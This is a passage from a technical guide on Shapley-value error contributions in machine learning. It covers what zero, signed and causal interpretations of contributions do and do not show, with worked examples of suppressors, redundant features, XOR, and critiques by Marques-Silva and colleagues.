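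With two features, a feature's residual is half the difference between the change in loss when it joins first and the change when it joins second. In the base example, feature 1 changes the loss by −24 or 0 and feature 2 changes it by −21 or +3, so both residuals are 12. Feature 2's contribution is −9, and subtracting or adding the residual gives back its two changes, −21 and +3. When the residual is larger than the absolute value of the contribution, as it is for feature 2, the feature lowers the loss in one order and raises it in the other. The residuals for the predictions are zero, so the 12 comes entirely from squaring the error.

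Conditional removal can also produce a residual in a model that adds up its features. For the model x1 + 3·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the features have a correlation of α, Kumar and colleagues find prediction contributions of 1 + α and 3 − α, and a residual of 2α for both features.

In an experiment with real data, a decision tree uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. For one light reading at 10 o'clock, adding the light level raises the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The Shapley value is −0.04, but the residual is 0.20, five times as large in magnitude.

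A residual measures the amount of variation but doesn't identify its cause, which could be an interaction, a correlation or the shape of the loss. Calculating it also requires the value of every subset of features, which in practice limits it to about 20 or 30 features. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) found that exact residuals took too much computation for language models and measured pairwise interactions instead. Kumar and colleagues left open whether residuals help people make better decisions about their models.

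## Does a contribution near zero mean that the feature does not matter?

A feature can matter even if its contribution is near zero. By the dummy property, a feature that never changes the loss gets an error contribution of zero, but the reverse does not hold, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance*. A zero can be the average of large effects with opposite signs. A useful feature can get a small contribution because it shares credit with many others, or a zero because the model ignores it.

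### Effects that cancel across orders

In the base example, both error contributions are zero when the true value is 3.5. The predictions for the four subsets are 0, 4, 3 and 7, so the losses are 12.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 12.25. Each feature lowers the loss by 12 if it joins first and raises it by 12 if it joins second, and these effects average to zero. Both features still matter a lot, since withholding either one would cut the loss from 12.25 to 0.25.

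A global contribution can cancel in the same way, even in a model that makes no errors. Let Z and U be independent quantities with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is Z, and we observe two features:

- X1 = Z + U
- X2 = U

X1 is a noisy measurement of the target and X2 measures the noise, so the model X1 − X2 predicts the target perfectly. Statisticians call a feature like X2 a suppressor. It is unrelated to the target by itself but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

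| Features available | Prediction, marginal removal | Average loss, marginal removal | Average loss, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 only | Z + U | 1 | 0.5 |
| X2 only | −U | 2 | 1 |
| both | Z | 0 | 0 |

With marginal removal, X2 raises the loss by 1 if it joins first and lowers it by 1 if it joins second, so its contribution is exactly 0. X1 gets −1. The rule for linear models also gives X2 a contribution of 0, because X2 has no covariance with the target. Yet the model depends on X2, since deleting it would raise the loss from 0 to 1, or to 0.5 if we retrained the model on X1 alone.

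With conditional removal, X2 gets −0.25 and X1 gets −0.75. The best prediction from X2 alone is 0, the same as with no features, so adding X2 first leaves the loss unchanged. Adding it second lowers the loss by 0.5.

Such cancellation cannot occur in a global contribution when the predictions are the best possible, features are removed conditionally, and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. Under these conditions no feature can raise the average loss, so an average of zero means that every change being averaged is zero. Raskutti and colleagues caution that cancellation is possible in principle in other games, and they know of no work showing how common it is for one such type, causal Shapley values.

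A quick way to check for cancellation is to compare the change the feature makes when it joins first with the change it makes when it joins last. For X2 with marginal removal, these changes are +1 and −1, which cancel when averaged. With more than two features, this check can miss effects that occur only in groups of intermediate size.

### Effects that cancel across cases

Local contributions can also cancel in a global average. In the model X1 − X2, the formula φᵢ = qᵢ(p₀ + p − 2y) gives X2 a local contribution of −U(0 + Z − 2Z) = UZ, which is +1 when Z and U are both 1 and −1 when Z is 1 and U is −1. The contributions average to zero because U and Z are independent, but almost none of them are zero.

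We can use such hidden effects only if we can tell the cases apart in advance. Suppose a model's only feature lowers the loss by 4 during the day and raises it by 4 at night, and there are equally many cases of each. The feature's global contribution is zero, but withholding it at night would lower the average loss by 2. We can't do the same with the barometer that is right on four days in five, because nobody knows beforehand which days it will get wrong.

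### Credit shared among copies

Suppose the target has variance 1 and the dataset contains k identical columns that all equal the target. With conditional removal, the loss falls from 1 to 0 when the first copy is added, and the others change nothing. Each copy comes first in 1/k of the orders, so its error contribution is −1/k. A single column gets −1, but each of 100 copies gets −0.01. Deleting every feature with a contribution smaller than 0.02 in size would remove all 100 copies and return the loss to 1.

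With marginal removal, the split depends on how the model uses the copies. If the model averages them all, each again gets −1/k. If it uses only one, that copy gets −1 and the others get zero. The two models make the same predictions on all real data, since the copies never differ there.

Exact copies are rare, but closely related measurements, such as several blood pressure readings from the same visit, share credit in a similar way. We can see their joint effect by treating the group as one player. In the example, a single player made of all 100 copies gets −1.

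Retraining without one feature at a time, as in LOCO, does not solve the problem. Raskutti and colleagues simulated a target that depended on three pairs of nearly identical features, and added 12 noise features. LOCO gave all six useful features little importance. Estimation error gave the noise features scores of similar size, so the useful ones did not stand out.

### Informative features that the model ignores

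A feature can also get zero because the model does not use the information it carries. Suppose the target is X1 + X2, where the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, but the model predicts X1 alone. The loss is 2 with no features and 1 with both. X2 gets zero under marginal removal because the model does not use it, and under conditional removal because it also carries no information about X1. A retrained model that used X2 would reduce the loss from 1 to 0.

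The zero correctly describes the existing model, but it doesn't measure how useful X2 could be to another one. A model may ignore an informative feature because its designer limited the number of features, or because the model cannot represent the relationship. For example, if the target is X² and X is normally distributed around 0, the best straight line is flat. X then gets a contribution of zero in a linear model, even though it determines the target completely. We can find a missed relationship like this by training a more flexible model, but not by calculating the first model's contributions more precisely.

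### Estimates too noisy to tell

Programs usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders and cases, so a small value may be sampling error. Covert and colleagues show that the variance of SAGE's estimates falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. With enough samples, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

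In the model X1 − X2 with marginal removal, if each sample consists of one random order and one random case, X2 changes the loss by 2UZ + U² when it joins first and by −U² when it joins second. For normally distributed Z and U, these changes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The interval is therefore about ±0.44 after 100 samples and ±0.044 after 10,000. More samples narrow the interval around zero, but they don't make it show that the zero is an average of +1 when X2 joins first and −1 when it joins second.

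These intervals cover only the uncertainty from randomly choosing orders and cases. They don't include the uncertainty from a small test dataset or how much the contribution would change if we retrained the model.

Averages of absolute values have a different problem with noise. Suppose a feature's true contribution is 0 in every case, but the estimates are too high by 0.1 in half the cases and too low by 0.1 in the rest. The signed average is still 0, but the average absolute value is 0.1, so the feature appears to have some effect. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) write in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that no method existed for putting confidence intervals on average absolute or squared prediction contributions, and they develop one. The absolute value is harder to handle than the square because its graph has a sharp corner at zero,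 where standard approximations fail. The paper replaces the absolute value with a smooth curve, tuned so that the interval is still valid for the true average absolute value.

Taking the minimum over orders, as MinShap does, biases estimates in the other direction. In a simulation by Raskutti and colleagues, each useful feature was highly correlated with another feature, so it made only a small difference once the other was included. Random error lowered some of the estimated differences, and MinShap gave every feature a value of zero.

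#### A study of agent components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) shows that small Shapley values from real experiments can be hard to interpret. The players are five components of a language-model agent, a system in which a language model works through a task in several steps. One component lets the model use a search tool. The other four are instructions to plan, to keep track of what it has found, to reason in a set format and to reflect on its progress.

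Liu tested all 32 combinations on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. The score was F1, which measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. A positive Shapley value here means a *better* score. Tool use dominated with +0.177. The values for three of the other components were much closer to zero:

| Component | Shapley value | Change when added to the other four | Combinations it improved |
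|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | +0.004 | 0.000 | 10 of 16 |
| Memory | −0.016 | −0.044 | 3 of 16 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.003 | 1 of 16 |

Planning's Shapley value has a 95% interval of −0.055 to −0.003, so it is statistically significant. The interval only just excludes zero, and Liu examined five components, so this result alone is modest evidence. However, planning also lowered the score when added to 15 of the 16 combinations of the other four components. Even so, removing it from the full agent would raise the score only from 0.210 to 0.213.

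Memory's Shapley value is not significant, but removing memory from the full agent would raise the score from 0.210 to 0.254. This single comparison is also noisy, but it shows why a value that is not significant doesn't mean the component makes no difference.

Reflection's near-zero value may hide a small harmful effect. Its separate effects range from −0.072 to +0.107 and average almost exactly zero, but part of this apparent cancellation was noise. All these scores come from one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. When Liu repeated some of the combinations with ten seeds, the largest gain, from adding reflection to planning, tool use and structured reasoning, changed from +0.107 to −0.011. The loss from adding reflection to tool use alone shrank from −0.072 to −0.040 but remained significant. Across the five combinations we can compare this way, reflection lowered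 the average score in four and raised it by 0.005 in the other.

The results also depend on the task. Reflection had a value near zero on HotpotQA but +0.065 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems scored by accuracy. A developer who dropped it because of the HotpotQA result would have lost a component that was useful for mathematics.

### Irrelevant in what sense?

Whether a zero shows that a feature is irrelevant depends on what we mean by irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues use "null importance" for a precise statement of what it means for a feature not to matter. They distinguish functional, statistical, risk-based and causal versions, and divide the statistical version into marginal and conditional irrelevance.

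With marginal removal and a fixed model, a zero error contribution does not establish any of them. The last column of the table gives a counterexample for each:

| Kind of irrelevance | The feature is irrelevant if | Relevant feature with a contribution of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing it never changes the model's output | X2 in the model X1 − X2 |
| Marginal statistical | it is independent of the target | the number of rooms, when the model prices flats by area alone |
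| Conditional statistical | it is independent of the target once we know all the other features | X2 in the model X1 − X2 |
| Risk-based | the lowest achievable loss is the same with and without it | X2 in the model X1 − X2 |
| Causal | setting it to another value would not change the distribution of the target | a cause that acts only through another feature, when the model uses only that other feature |

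A non-zero contribution is more informative than a contribution of zero. Marginal removal always gives zero to a feature that the model does not use, so a non-zero contribution proves that the model uses the feature, provided that the number is exact.

We can conclude much more from a zero when the model makes the best possible predictions and we use conditional removal. A global contribution of zero then means that the feature adds nothing to any group of other features. If the loss is cross-entropy, the feature is also independent of the target, both by itself and given any group of the others, and we can leave it out without raising the lowest achievable loss.

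A contribution near zero supports a weaker conclusion under squared error, because the best prediction depends only on the average outcome for given inputs. Suppose the target averages 0 whether a warning light is on or off, but its standard deviation is 1 when the light is off and 10 when it is on. The best prediction is 0 in both situations, so the light's error contribution is zero. The light still matters to someone who needs to know how far off the prediction might be.

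Even a zero from the best possible model does not rule out a causal effect, because a hidden common cause could offset it. Raskutti and colleagues show that statistical independence and causal irrelevance are equivalent if, for example, the feature's values were assigned at random.

A feature can also be irrelevant in one of these senses and still have a nonzero contribution. In Zheng and Raskutti's chain of three features, for example, X1 is irrelevant in the risk-based sense but has an error contribution of −1/3. Raskutti and colleagues simulated two chains of this kind, and SAGE did worse than all the other methods they tested at giving the unneeded earlier features low importance. This is evidence against using SAGE to find features to delete, but not against using it to describe which features carry information about the target.

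### Decisive features that get zero

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object most forcefully to treating a zero contribution as a sign that a feature is unimportant. Their examples concern contributions to a prediction, so they involve no true outcome or error. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed from it.

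*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a small example. A model has two features, x1 and x2, which can each be 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely. It predicts 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it predicts −1/2 if x2 is 0 and 3/2 if x2 is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), where x1 alone guarantees the prediction of 1.

| Features known | Average prediction |
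|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Learning x1 first raises the average prediction by 1/4, and learning it second lowers the prediction by 1/4. These changes average to 0, so x1 gets a Shapley value of 0 even though knowing x1 is enough to determine the prediction. The other feature gets 1/4, although it makes no difference once we know x1.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives a more concrete version, in which a model predicts how many extracurricular activities a student does. For every honours student it predicts one. For other students it predicts four or seven if they study arts, depending on whether they come from an urban household, and none if they study anything else. For an honours science student from an urban household, honours status gets a contribution of 0, the urban household +0.08 and the field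 of study −0.5. If we change the predictions for non-honours arts students from four and seven to two and three, honours status gets the largest contribution instead, even though the model still predicts one activity for every honours student.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), an earlier version of the article, also argues that the sign of a score does not indicate whether a feature is relevant. In its example, a decision tree with four features predicts 0. The one irrelevant feature has the largest score, +0.1719, and each of the three relevant ones has −0.1198. The paper argues that the irrelevant feature plays no role in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it. This answers the possible defence that the signs separate the features that pushed towards 0 from the one that pushed away from it.

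They are right that the sign does not indicate relevance in their sense, but it does show the direction in which a feature moved the prediction, averaged over the orders. The average prediction over all inputs is 3/16. It doubles to 3/8 once we know the irrelevant feature's value, which explains part of that feature's positive score. The four scores sum to −3/16, the change from the average prediction to 0.

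Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, with 16 possible inputs each. In 99.67% of the functions, at least one input gives an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. In 11.90%, at least one input gives a relevant feature a score of zero. This second problem looks less frequent when counted by input, since a relevant feature gets zero for 43,008 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about 4%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with such problems exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three, so the problems are not limited to tiny models. The proof does not show how often they occur in models trained on real data.

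#### What the examples mean for errors

The same tree gives different results when we divide its error between x1 and x2. Suppose the true value is 1, so the prediction is correct. If we average the predictions before taking the squared error, the loss is 1/16 with no features, 0 with x1, 1/16 with x2 and 0 with both. The error contributions are −1/16 for x1 and 0 for x2, which agrees with Huang and Marques-Silva's idea of relevance.

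The agreement is partly luck, because if we average the losses instead, the contributions are −3/8 and −1/4, and the irrelevant feature gets credit again. A feature can also be essential to accuracy and still get an error contribution of zero, as the suppressor does in the model X1 − X2.

#### Two meanings of relevance

The disagreement comes largely from two meanings of relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva ask which features are enough to guarantee a particular prediction. Shapley values describe how the prediction moves away from the average as we learn the features one by one. In the small tree, learning that x2 is 1 before we know x1 raises the average prediction from 3/4 to 5/4, so x2's non-zero score is correct in this second sense. Raskutti and colleagues hold that we should judge a method against the notion of irrelevance it is meant to capture. By that standard, the examples do not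 show that Shapley values are wrong in general.

Létoffé and colleagues cite earlier work on Shapley values for the common interpretation that a value of 0 indicates no contribution, and the small tree is a clear counterexample. Anyone who uses the scores to decide which features a reviewer may ignore could overlook the one feature that determined the outcome.

Létoffé and colleagues blame the game to which researchers apply Shapley's formula, rather than the formula itself, and propose a different game. In their game, a group of features has the value 1 if the features' actual values guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the small tree, x1 alone has the value 1 and x2 alone has the value 0, so the new scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. They prove that a feature's score in this game is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant in their sense.

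For numerical predictions, the repaired scores depend on how close two predictions must be to count as the same. If predictions that differ by up to 0.5 count as the same, x2 = 1 also guarantees the same prediction, because the only possible predictions when x2 = 1 are 1 and 3/2. Each feature is then sufficient alone, and both scores become 1/2.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compare SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the repaired scores. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so an input outside the sample could still break it. On 11 datasets, they score how well the two programs agree on the top five features, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, but the average scores range from 0 for images of handwritten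 digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. Low agreement would not show which program is better, because the two measure different things.

The repaired scores cannot replace error contributions. They are never negative, so their sign gives no information. Their calculation also does not use the true outcome, so a feature that guarantees a badly wrong prediction gets the same score as one that guarantees a correct prediction.

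## Is a signed contribution evidence of correlation?

A signed error contribution can be evidence that a feature is related to the target, but only under conditions that many calculations do not meet. Even then, we cannot tell from the sign whether the relationship is positive or negative. We also cannot tell from a contribution whether the feature is correlated with the size of the error. For example, if a chart gives floor area a contribution of −12, it does not follow that larger flats cost more or that the model makes smaller errors on them.

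### Correlation with the size of the error

To find out whether a feature is correlated with the error, we compare different cases and check whether the loss is larger where the feature is high. We calculate an error contribution by comparing the losses on the same case with and without the feature.

Suppose X has mean 0 and variance 1, the target Y equals X, and the model predicts X. The loss is 0 in every case, so it does not vary with X. But without X the model would predict 0 and the average loss would be 1, so X has an error contribution of −1.

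The opposite happens when the noise in the target grows with a feature that the model ignores. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give an example with two independent features, X and Z, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The target is normally distributed with mean X and standard deviation Z. They use this example to show that Z gets no share of the prediction. Z also gets no share of the squared error, because the best prediction is X whether or not we know Z. Yet the average squared error is 1/12 when Z is below 1/2 and 7/12 when it is above.

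A feature can lower a model's average error even when the error is larger at high values of the feature. Suppose X is 1 or 5 with equal probability. When X is 1, the target is 1, and when X is 5, the target is 4 or 6 with equal probability. A model that predicts X has a squared error of 0 when X is 1 and 1 when X is 5, which averages 0.5. Without X, the model would predict 3 everywhere and its average squared error would be 4.5, so X's contribution is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4.

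The problem remains if the model in the example with Z predicts a whole distribution for Y and we measure its log-loss. Z gets a negative contribution because it shows how wide the distribution should be, but the average log-loss still rises as Z increases because noisier outcomes are harder to predict.

### Comparing errors directly

The simplest way to answer the question about the error is to group the cases by the feature's value and compare the average loss in each group. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes software that does this. Its heatmap splits the data by one or two features and shows the error rate in each cell. Its decision tree searches for combinations of features that separate the model's errors from its successes, and shows each group's error rate and share of all errors. Both measures are useful because a very small group can have a high error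 rate but account for few errors.

Comparing errors across groups of X values is usually more informative than a single correlation coefficient. If Y equals X and a model always predicts 0, its squared error is X². When X is normally distributed with mean 0, this error is uncorrelated with X, even though X determines it completely. Comparing groups would show large errors for the lowest and highest values of X and small errors in the middle.

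Someone also has to decide how large a difference matters. *GH-ESD* (2025) presents a method for finding groups of images on which a vision model does badly. It describes the traditional rule, under which a group counts as a problem if its average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold. In the example with Z, the overall average is 1/3, and the average for cases with Z above 1/2 exceeds it by 1/4. A threshold of 0.2 would flag these cases, but 0.3 would not. Because such thresholds are sensitive to noise, *GH-ESD* instead checks whether the error rises consistently as cases fit a description more closely.

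A metamodel, such as the one Inácio and colleagues trained to predict large forecasting errors, can relate the error to many features together.

### The sign does not give the direction

The other possible correlation is between the feature and the target. The table shows five models with a single feature X, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is squared error and the reference point is the average prediction.

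| Target | Prediction | Correlation of X with the target | Error contribution of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | +1 | −1 |
| −X | −X | −1 | −1 |
| X² | X² | 0 | −2 |
| X | −X | +1 | +3 |
| unrelated to X, with mean 0 and variance 1 | X | 0 | +1 |

The first two rows have opposite correlations but the same contribution, because X is equally useful in both. The first and fourth rows have the same correlation but contributions of opposite sign, because the fourth model uses X in the wrong direction. In the third row, X is uncorrelated with the target, yet it determines the target and removes all the error.

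Covert and colleagues note a general property that leads to the same conclusion. SAGE values do not change if we replace a feature with a reversible transformation of it and the model undoes the transformation before predicting. For example, multiplying a feature by −1 reverses its correlation with the target but does not change its contribution.

We can find the direction of a feature's correlation with the target by plotting the target against the feature. Plotting the feature's prediction contributions against its values instead shows which way the model uses the feature. These directions can differ even in a perfect model. For example, in the model 2·X1 − 2·X2, which predicts the target Z exactly, X2 has a negative coefficient but a positive correlation with Z.

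### Association alone and association given other features

Correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Association is broader and includes any statistical dependence, such as the one between X and X². Ewald and colleagues distinguish between a feature associated with the target by itself and one associated with it given other features.

Ewald and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is related to a disease at all, whether it is still needed for the best prediction once all the others are available, or whether a chosen set of them could replace it. Ewald and colleagues stress that no single importance score can answer more than one of these questions.

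A feature can be associated with the target on its own but not after conditioning on the other features. If Y equals X1, and X2 is X1 plus noise, X2 carries information about Y but adds nothing once we know X1.

The reverse occurs in the XOR example, where the target is 1 if exactly one of two fair coin flips is heads and 0 otherwise. Each flip is independent of the target, since knowing it leaves the probability of a 1 at 1/2, but the two flips together determine the target.

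| Flips available | Best prediction | Squared error | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.693 |
| first only | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.693 |
| second only | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.693 |
| both | 0 or 1, always correct | 0 | 0 |

Each flip leaves the loss unchanged if it is added first and removes the whole loss if it is added second. Its error contribution is therefore −1/8 for squared error and −0.347 for log-loss, even though its correlation with the target is zero. The suppressor's contribution of −0.25 under conditional removal arises in the same way.

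### What the contribution measures in the best case

For the best possible model, conditional removal and cross-entropy loss, Covert and colleagues derive exactly what a global contribution measures. The average loss with the features in S is then the conditional entropy H(Y | X_S), the uncertainty about the target that remains when we know those features. Adding feature i changes the loss by

$$H(Y\mid X_{S\cup\{i\}})-H(Y\mid X_S)=-I(Y;X_i\mid X_S)$$

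where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount that feature i reveals about the target to someone who already knows the features in S. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the feature and the target are independent given S. With the usual Shapley weights, the error contribution is

$$\phi_i=-\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,I(Y;X_i\mid X_S)$$

In the XOR example, the mutual information between one flip and the target is 0 without the other flip and 0.693 with it. The size of the contribution is the average of the two, 0.347.

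Now suppose we pair the barometer that is right on four days in five with a second one that always gives the same reading. Either barometer alone provides 0.193 nats of information about rain, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets a contribution of −0.096. Each barometer's contribution comes entirely from its association with the outcome when considered alone, while the flip's comes entirely from its association with the outcome given the other feature. We cannot tell from a contribution which kind of association produced it.

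For squared error there is a similar result, in which the conditional mutual information becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S,X_i]\mid X_S\bigr)\bigr]$$

This is how much the best prediction still varies with feature i when we know the features in S. It is zero for feature Z, which affects only the noise.

### What zero and non-zero values imply

Ewald and colleagues turn these results into rules about association. The rules in the table assume that the model makes the best possible predictions for the chosen loss. The "not zero" column applies to both squared error and cross-entropy, while the "zero" column applies only to cross-entropy.

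| Quantity | Removal | If it is not zero | If it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average loss when the feature joins first | conditional, or marginal if the feature is independent of all the others | feature and target are associated | they are independent |
| Change in average loss when the feature joins last | conditional | they are associated given all the other features | they are independent given all the other features |
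| SAGE value | conditional | they are associated given at least one group of other features, which may be the empty group | they are independent given every group |
| SAGE value | marginal | no general rule | no general rule |

A non-zero SAGE value is therefore fairly weak evidence even in the best case, because it does not identify which group of features the association is conditional on. The changes in the model's error when the feature is added first and when it is added last are more specific.

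Marginal SAGE values have a clear meaning in some special cases. If the features are mutually independent, the two removal methods agree and the rule for conditional SAGE values applies. In the best linear model, the rule φᵢ = −βᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, Y) means that only a feature correlated with the target can have a non-zero contribution.

Outside such cases, marginal removal can give credit or blame to features unrelated to the target. In one of the guide's examples, Y is independent of X1, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and all three variables have mean 0 and variance 1. The model X1 − X2 always predicts 0, the best possible prediction. Yet with marginal removal, X1 raises the loss from 1 to 2 when it is added first.

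The full contributions happen to cancel to zero in that example, but a small change to the model prevents this. Suppose the features are normally distributed and the model is X1·(X1 − X2), which also predicts 0 on all real data. With marginal removal, the average loss is 1 with no features, 4 with X1 alone, 2 with X2 alone and 1 with both. X1 gets +1 and X2 gets −1, so X1 looks harmful and X2 looks helpful even though they are identical and unrelated to the target.

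Marginal removal can also miss associations. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) reports a simulation with four features that together explain 88% of the variation in the outcome. Two of them, C2 and G, depend on a third, D. G's share of R², where positive means a better fit, is 0.11 with marginal removal and 0.25 with conditional removal. C2's share is 0.00 with marginal removal and 0.02 with conditional removal. Only conditional removal credits C2 and G for the information they carry about D.

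The method of removing features also affects published SAGE values. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal but use marginal removal in their experiments, because sampling from the conditional distribution is difficult. They acknowledge that the values then lose their link to mutual information.

The assumption about the model is also hard to satisfy. In the last row of the table of five models, X is unrelated to the target, but both removal methods give it a contribution of +1 because the model uses it. Ewald and colleagues write that being certain a model is the best possible one is virtually impossible in practice. A small non-zero contribution could therefore come from a flaw in the model rather than an association in the data.

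### Testing the rules on simulated data

The simulation that gave Ewald and colleagues inconclusive marginal SAGE values for a linear model also tests the rule for conditional removal. The target was X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus a little noise. X4 was a slightly noisy copy of X3, so X3 was also associated with the target, but X1 and X2 were not.

SAGE values with conditional removal correctly identified X3, X4 and X5. Marginal removal gave similar results for a random forest trained on the same data. Both the random forest and the linear model predicted the test data almost perfectly, so high accuracy alone did not show whether the marginal values could be trusted.

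The guide states that only X5 is associated with the target given all the other features, but by its own formula X4 is too, because the target depends on X4 itself and X4 still varies a little when we know X3. If the noise figures in the guide are standard deviations, as the reported test error suggests, leaving out X4 raises the lowest achievable loss from 0.01 to about 0.03, while leaving out X5 raises it to about 2. The guide's charts scale every value to that of the most important feature, so X4 would appear at about 1% of X5, which is easy to mistake for zero.

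### A larger contribution is not a stronger association

Ma and Tourani (2020) point out in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* that each change in the Shapley formula tests whether a feature and the target are independent given one particular group of other features, but that adding up the changes loses this information.

In one of their examples, A, B and C are independent features with variance 4. The target is A + B + C plus noise with variance 4, and a fourth feature, S, is A + B + C plus independent noise with the same variance. The Shapley values divide the R² of the best linear model among the features, so positive values mean a better fit. S adds 9/16 to R² if it joins first, 1/3 after one other feature, 1/8 after two and nothing after all three. The average, 0.255, is S's Shapley value, while A, B and C get 0.165 each. S has the largest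 contribution even though it is the only feature that is independent of the target given the other three.

### Testing for association directly

If we only want to know whether a feature is associated with the target, error contributions are a roundabout way to find out. Ewald and colleagues suggest testing for independence directly. To check for association alone, we can also train a model on that one feature and see whether it beats a constant prediction. To check for association given the other features, we can retrain the model without the feature and compare the losses.

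Direct tests can miss associations too. One of them, the generalized covariance measure, subtracts what the other features predict about both the feature and the target, then checks whether the two remainders are correlated. Raskutti and colleagues note that it can miss non-linear relationships. XOR is an example. The target rises with the first flip when the second is tails and falls with it when the second is heads, so the covariance is zero. A comparison of losses would find the association, because adding the first flip to a model that uses only the second cuts the squared error from 1/4 to 0.

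## Is a signed contribution evidence of cause?

With marginal removal, a signed error contribution is evidence of cause only in the sense that it measures how the model's loss responds when we replace the model's inputs. To learn what would happen if we changed the variable itself, or why a prediction failed, we need an experiment or knowledge of how the data arise.

### Three causal claims

Someone who calls a feature a cause of the error could mean any of three things:

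- Changing the model's input changes its loss.
- Changing the variable in the world changes the outcome or the model's error.
- The feature is the reason why the model failed in this case.

A feature can affect a model's error without affecting the outcome the model predicts. Consider the barometer that is right on four days in five. If someone moves its needle at random, the model predicts 0.8 or 0.2 regardless of the weather, and its average loss rises from 0.16 to 0.34, but it still rains on the same days.

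A variable that causes the outcome can have a negative error contribution even though changing it leaves the model's error the same. Suppose a crop's yield equals the dose of fertilizer, in suitable units, and a model predicts that the yield will equal the recorded dose. The dose has a negative error contribution. If a farmer adds one more unit and records it, the yield and the prediction both rise by 1 and the error stays at 0. If a clerk records one unit too many, the yield stays the same and the squared error rises to 1.

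A variable can affect the error even if its contribution is zero. Suppose vibration makes a machine's output more erratic without changing the average output. The prediction that minimizes squared error ignores vibration, so its contribution is zero. Damping the vibration would still reduce the error.

To say why a model failed, we also need to know what should have happened instead. In the base example, the model predicts 4 + 3 = 7 and the true value is 5. Suppose feature 2 comes from a faulty sensor that should have read 1. With that reading, the prediction would have been right, so the fault explains the whole error, yet feature 2's contribution is −9. If the fault were instead in feature 1, which should have read 2, the contributions would still be −12 for feature 1 and −9 for feature 2. If we know the correct readings, we can make the contributions reflect the fault by using those readings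 as the reference point. When feature 2 is the faulty one, the reference is (4, 1), which gives feature 2 a contribution of +4 and feature 1 a contribution of 0.

### Marginal removal as an intervention on the inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (2020) that marginal removal is the right way to explain a model because it corresponds to an intervention. They separate each variable in the world, such as a patient's blood pressure, from the entry that the model receives for it. The entries cause the model's output, since the program computes the output from them, but they do not cause each other. If we overwrite the blood pressure entry, the age entry does not change, even though blood pressure and age are correlated among patients.

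In causal notation, do(X_S = x_S) means that we set the inputs in S to the values x_S, as opposed to observing that they have those values. The other inputs keep their usual distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid \operatorname{do}(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where f is the model and S̄ contains the inputs that are not in S. The right-hand side is the average prediction under marginal removal. Conditional removal instead tells us what to expect after observing those values, not after setting them.

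The argument also applies to errors, because overwriting an input doesn't change the true outcome. If we average the losses, the loss for a subset is the model's expected loss after we replace the absent inputs with random background values. The barometer's global contribution is then 0.16 − 0.34 = −0.18, which is the difference in expected loss between leaving the needle alone and moving it at random. If we average the predictions first, the contribution is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, because the starting level is the loss of a constant forecast of 0.5, which this model never makes.

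Marginal removal therefore supports the claim about the model's inputs. With several features, the Shapley value averages the effects of many such interventions, so it may not match the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed.

A signed contribution does not support a causal claim about the world. Sarpong and Commey describe marginal removal as a hard intervention, but they warn that most attribution methods measure associations and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arise. Researchers rarely state these assumptions. The two remarks are compatible because the intervention changes the blood pressure value the model receives, not the patient's actual blood pressure.

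### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

An example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, shows how easily a contribution can suggest a false cause. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose level is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

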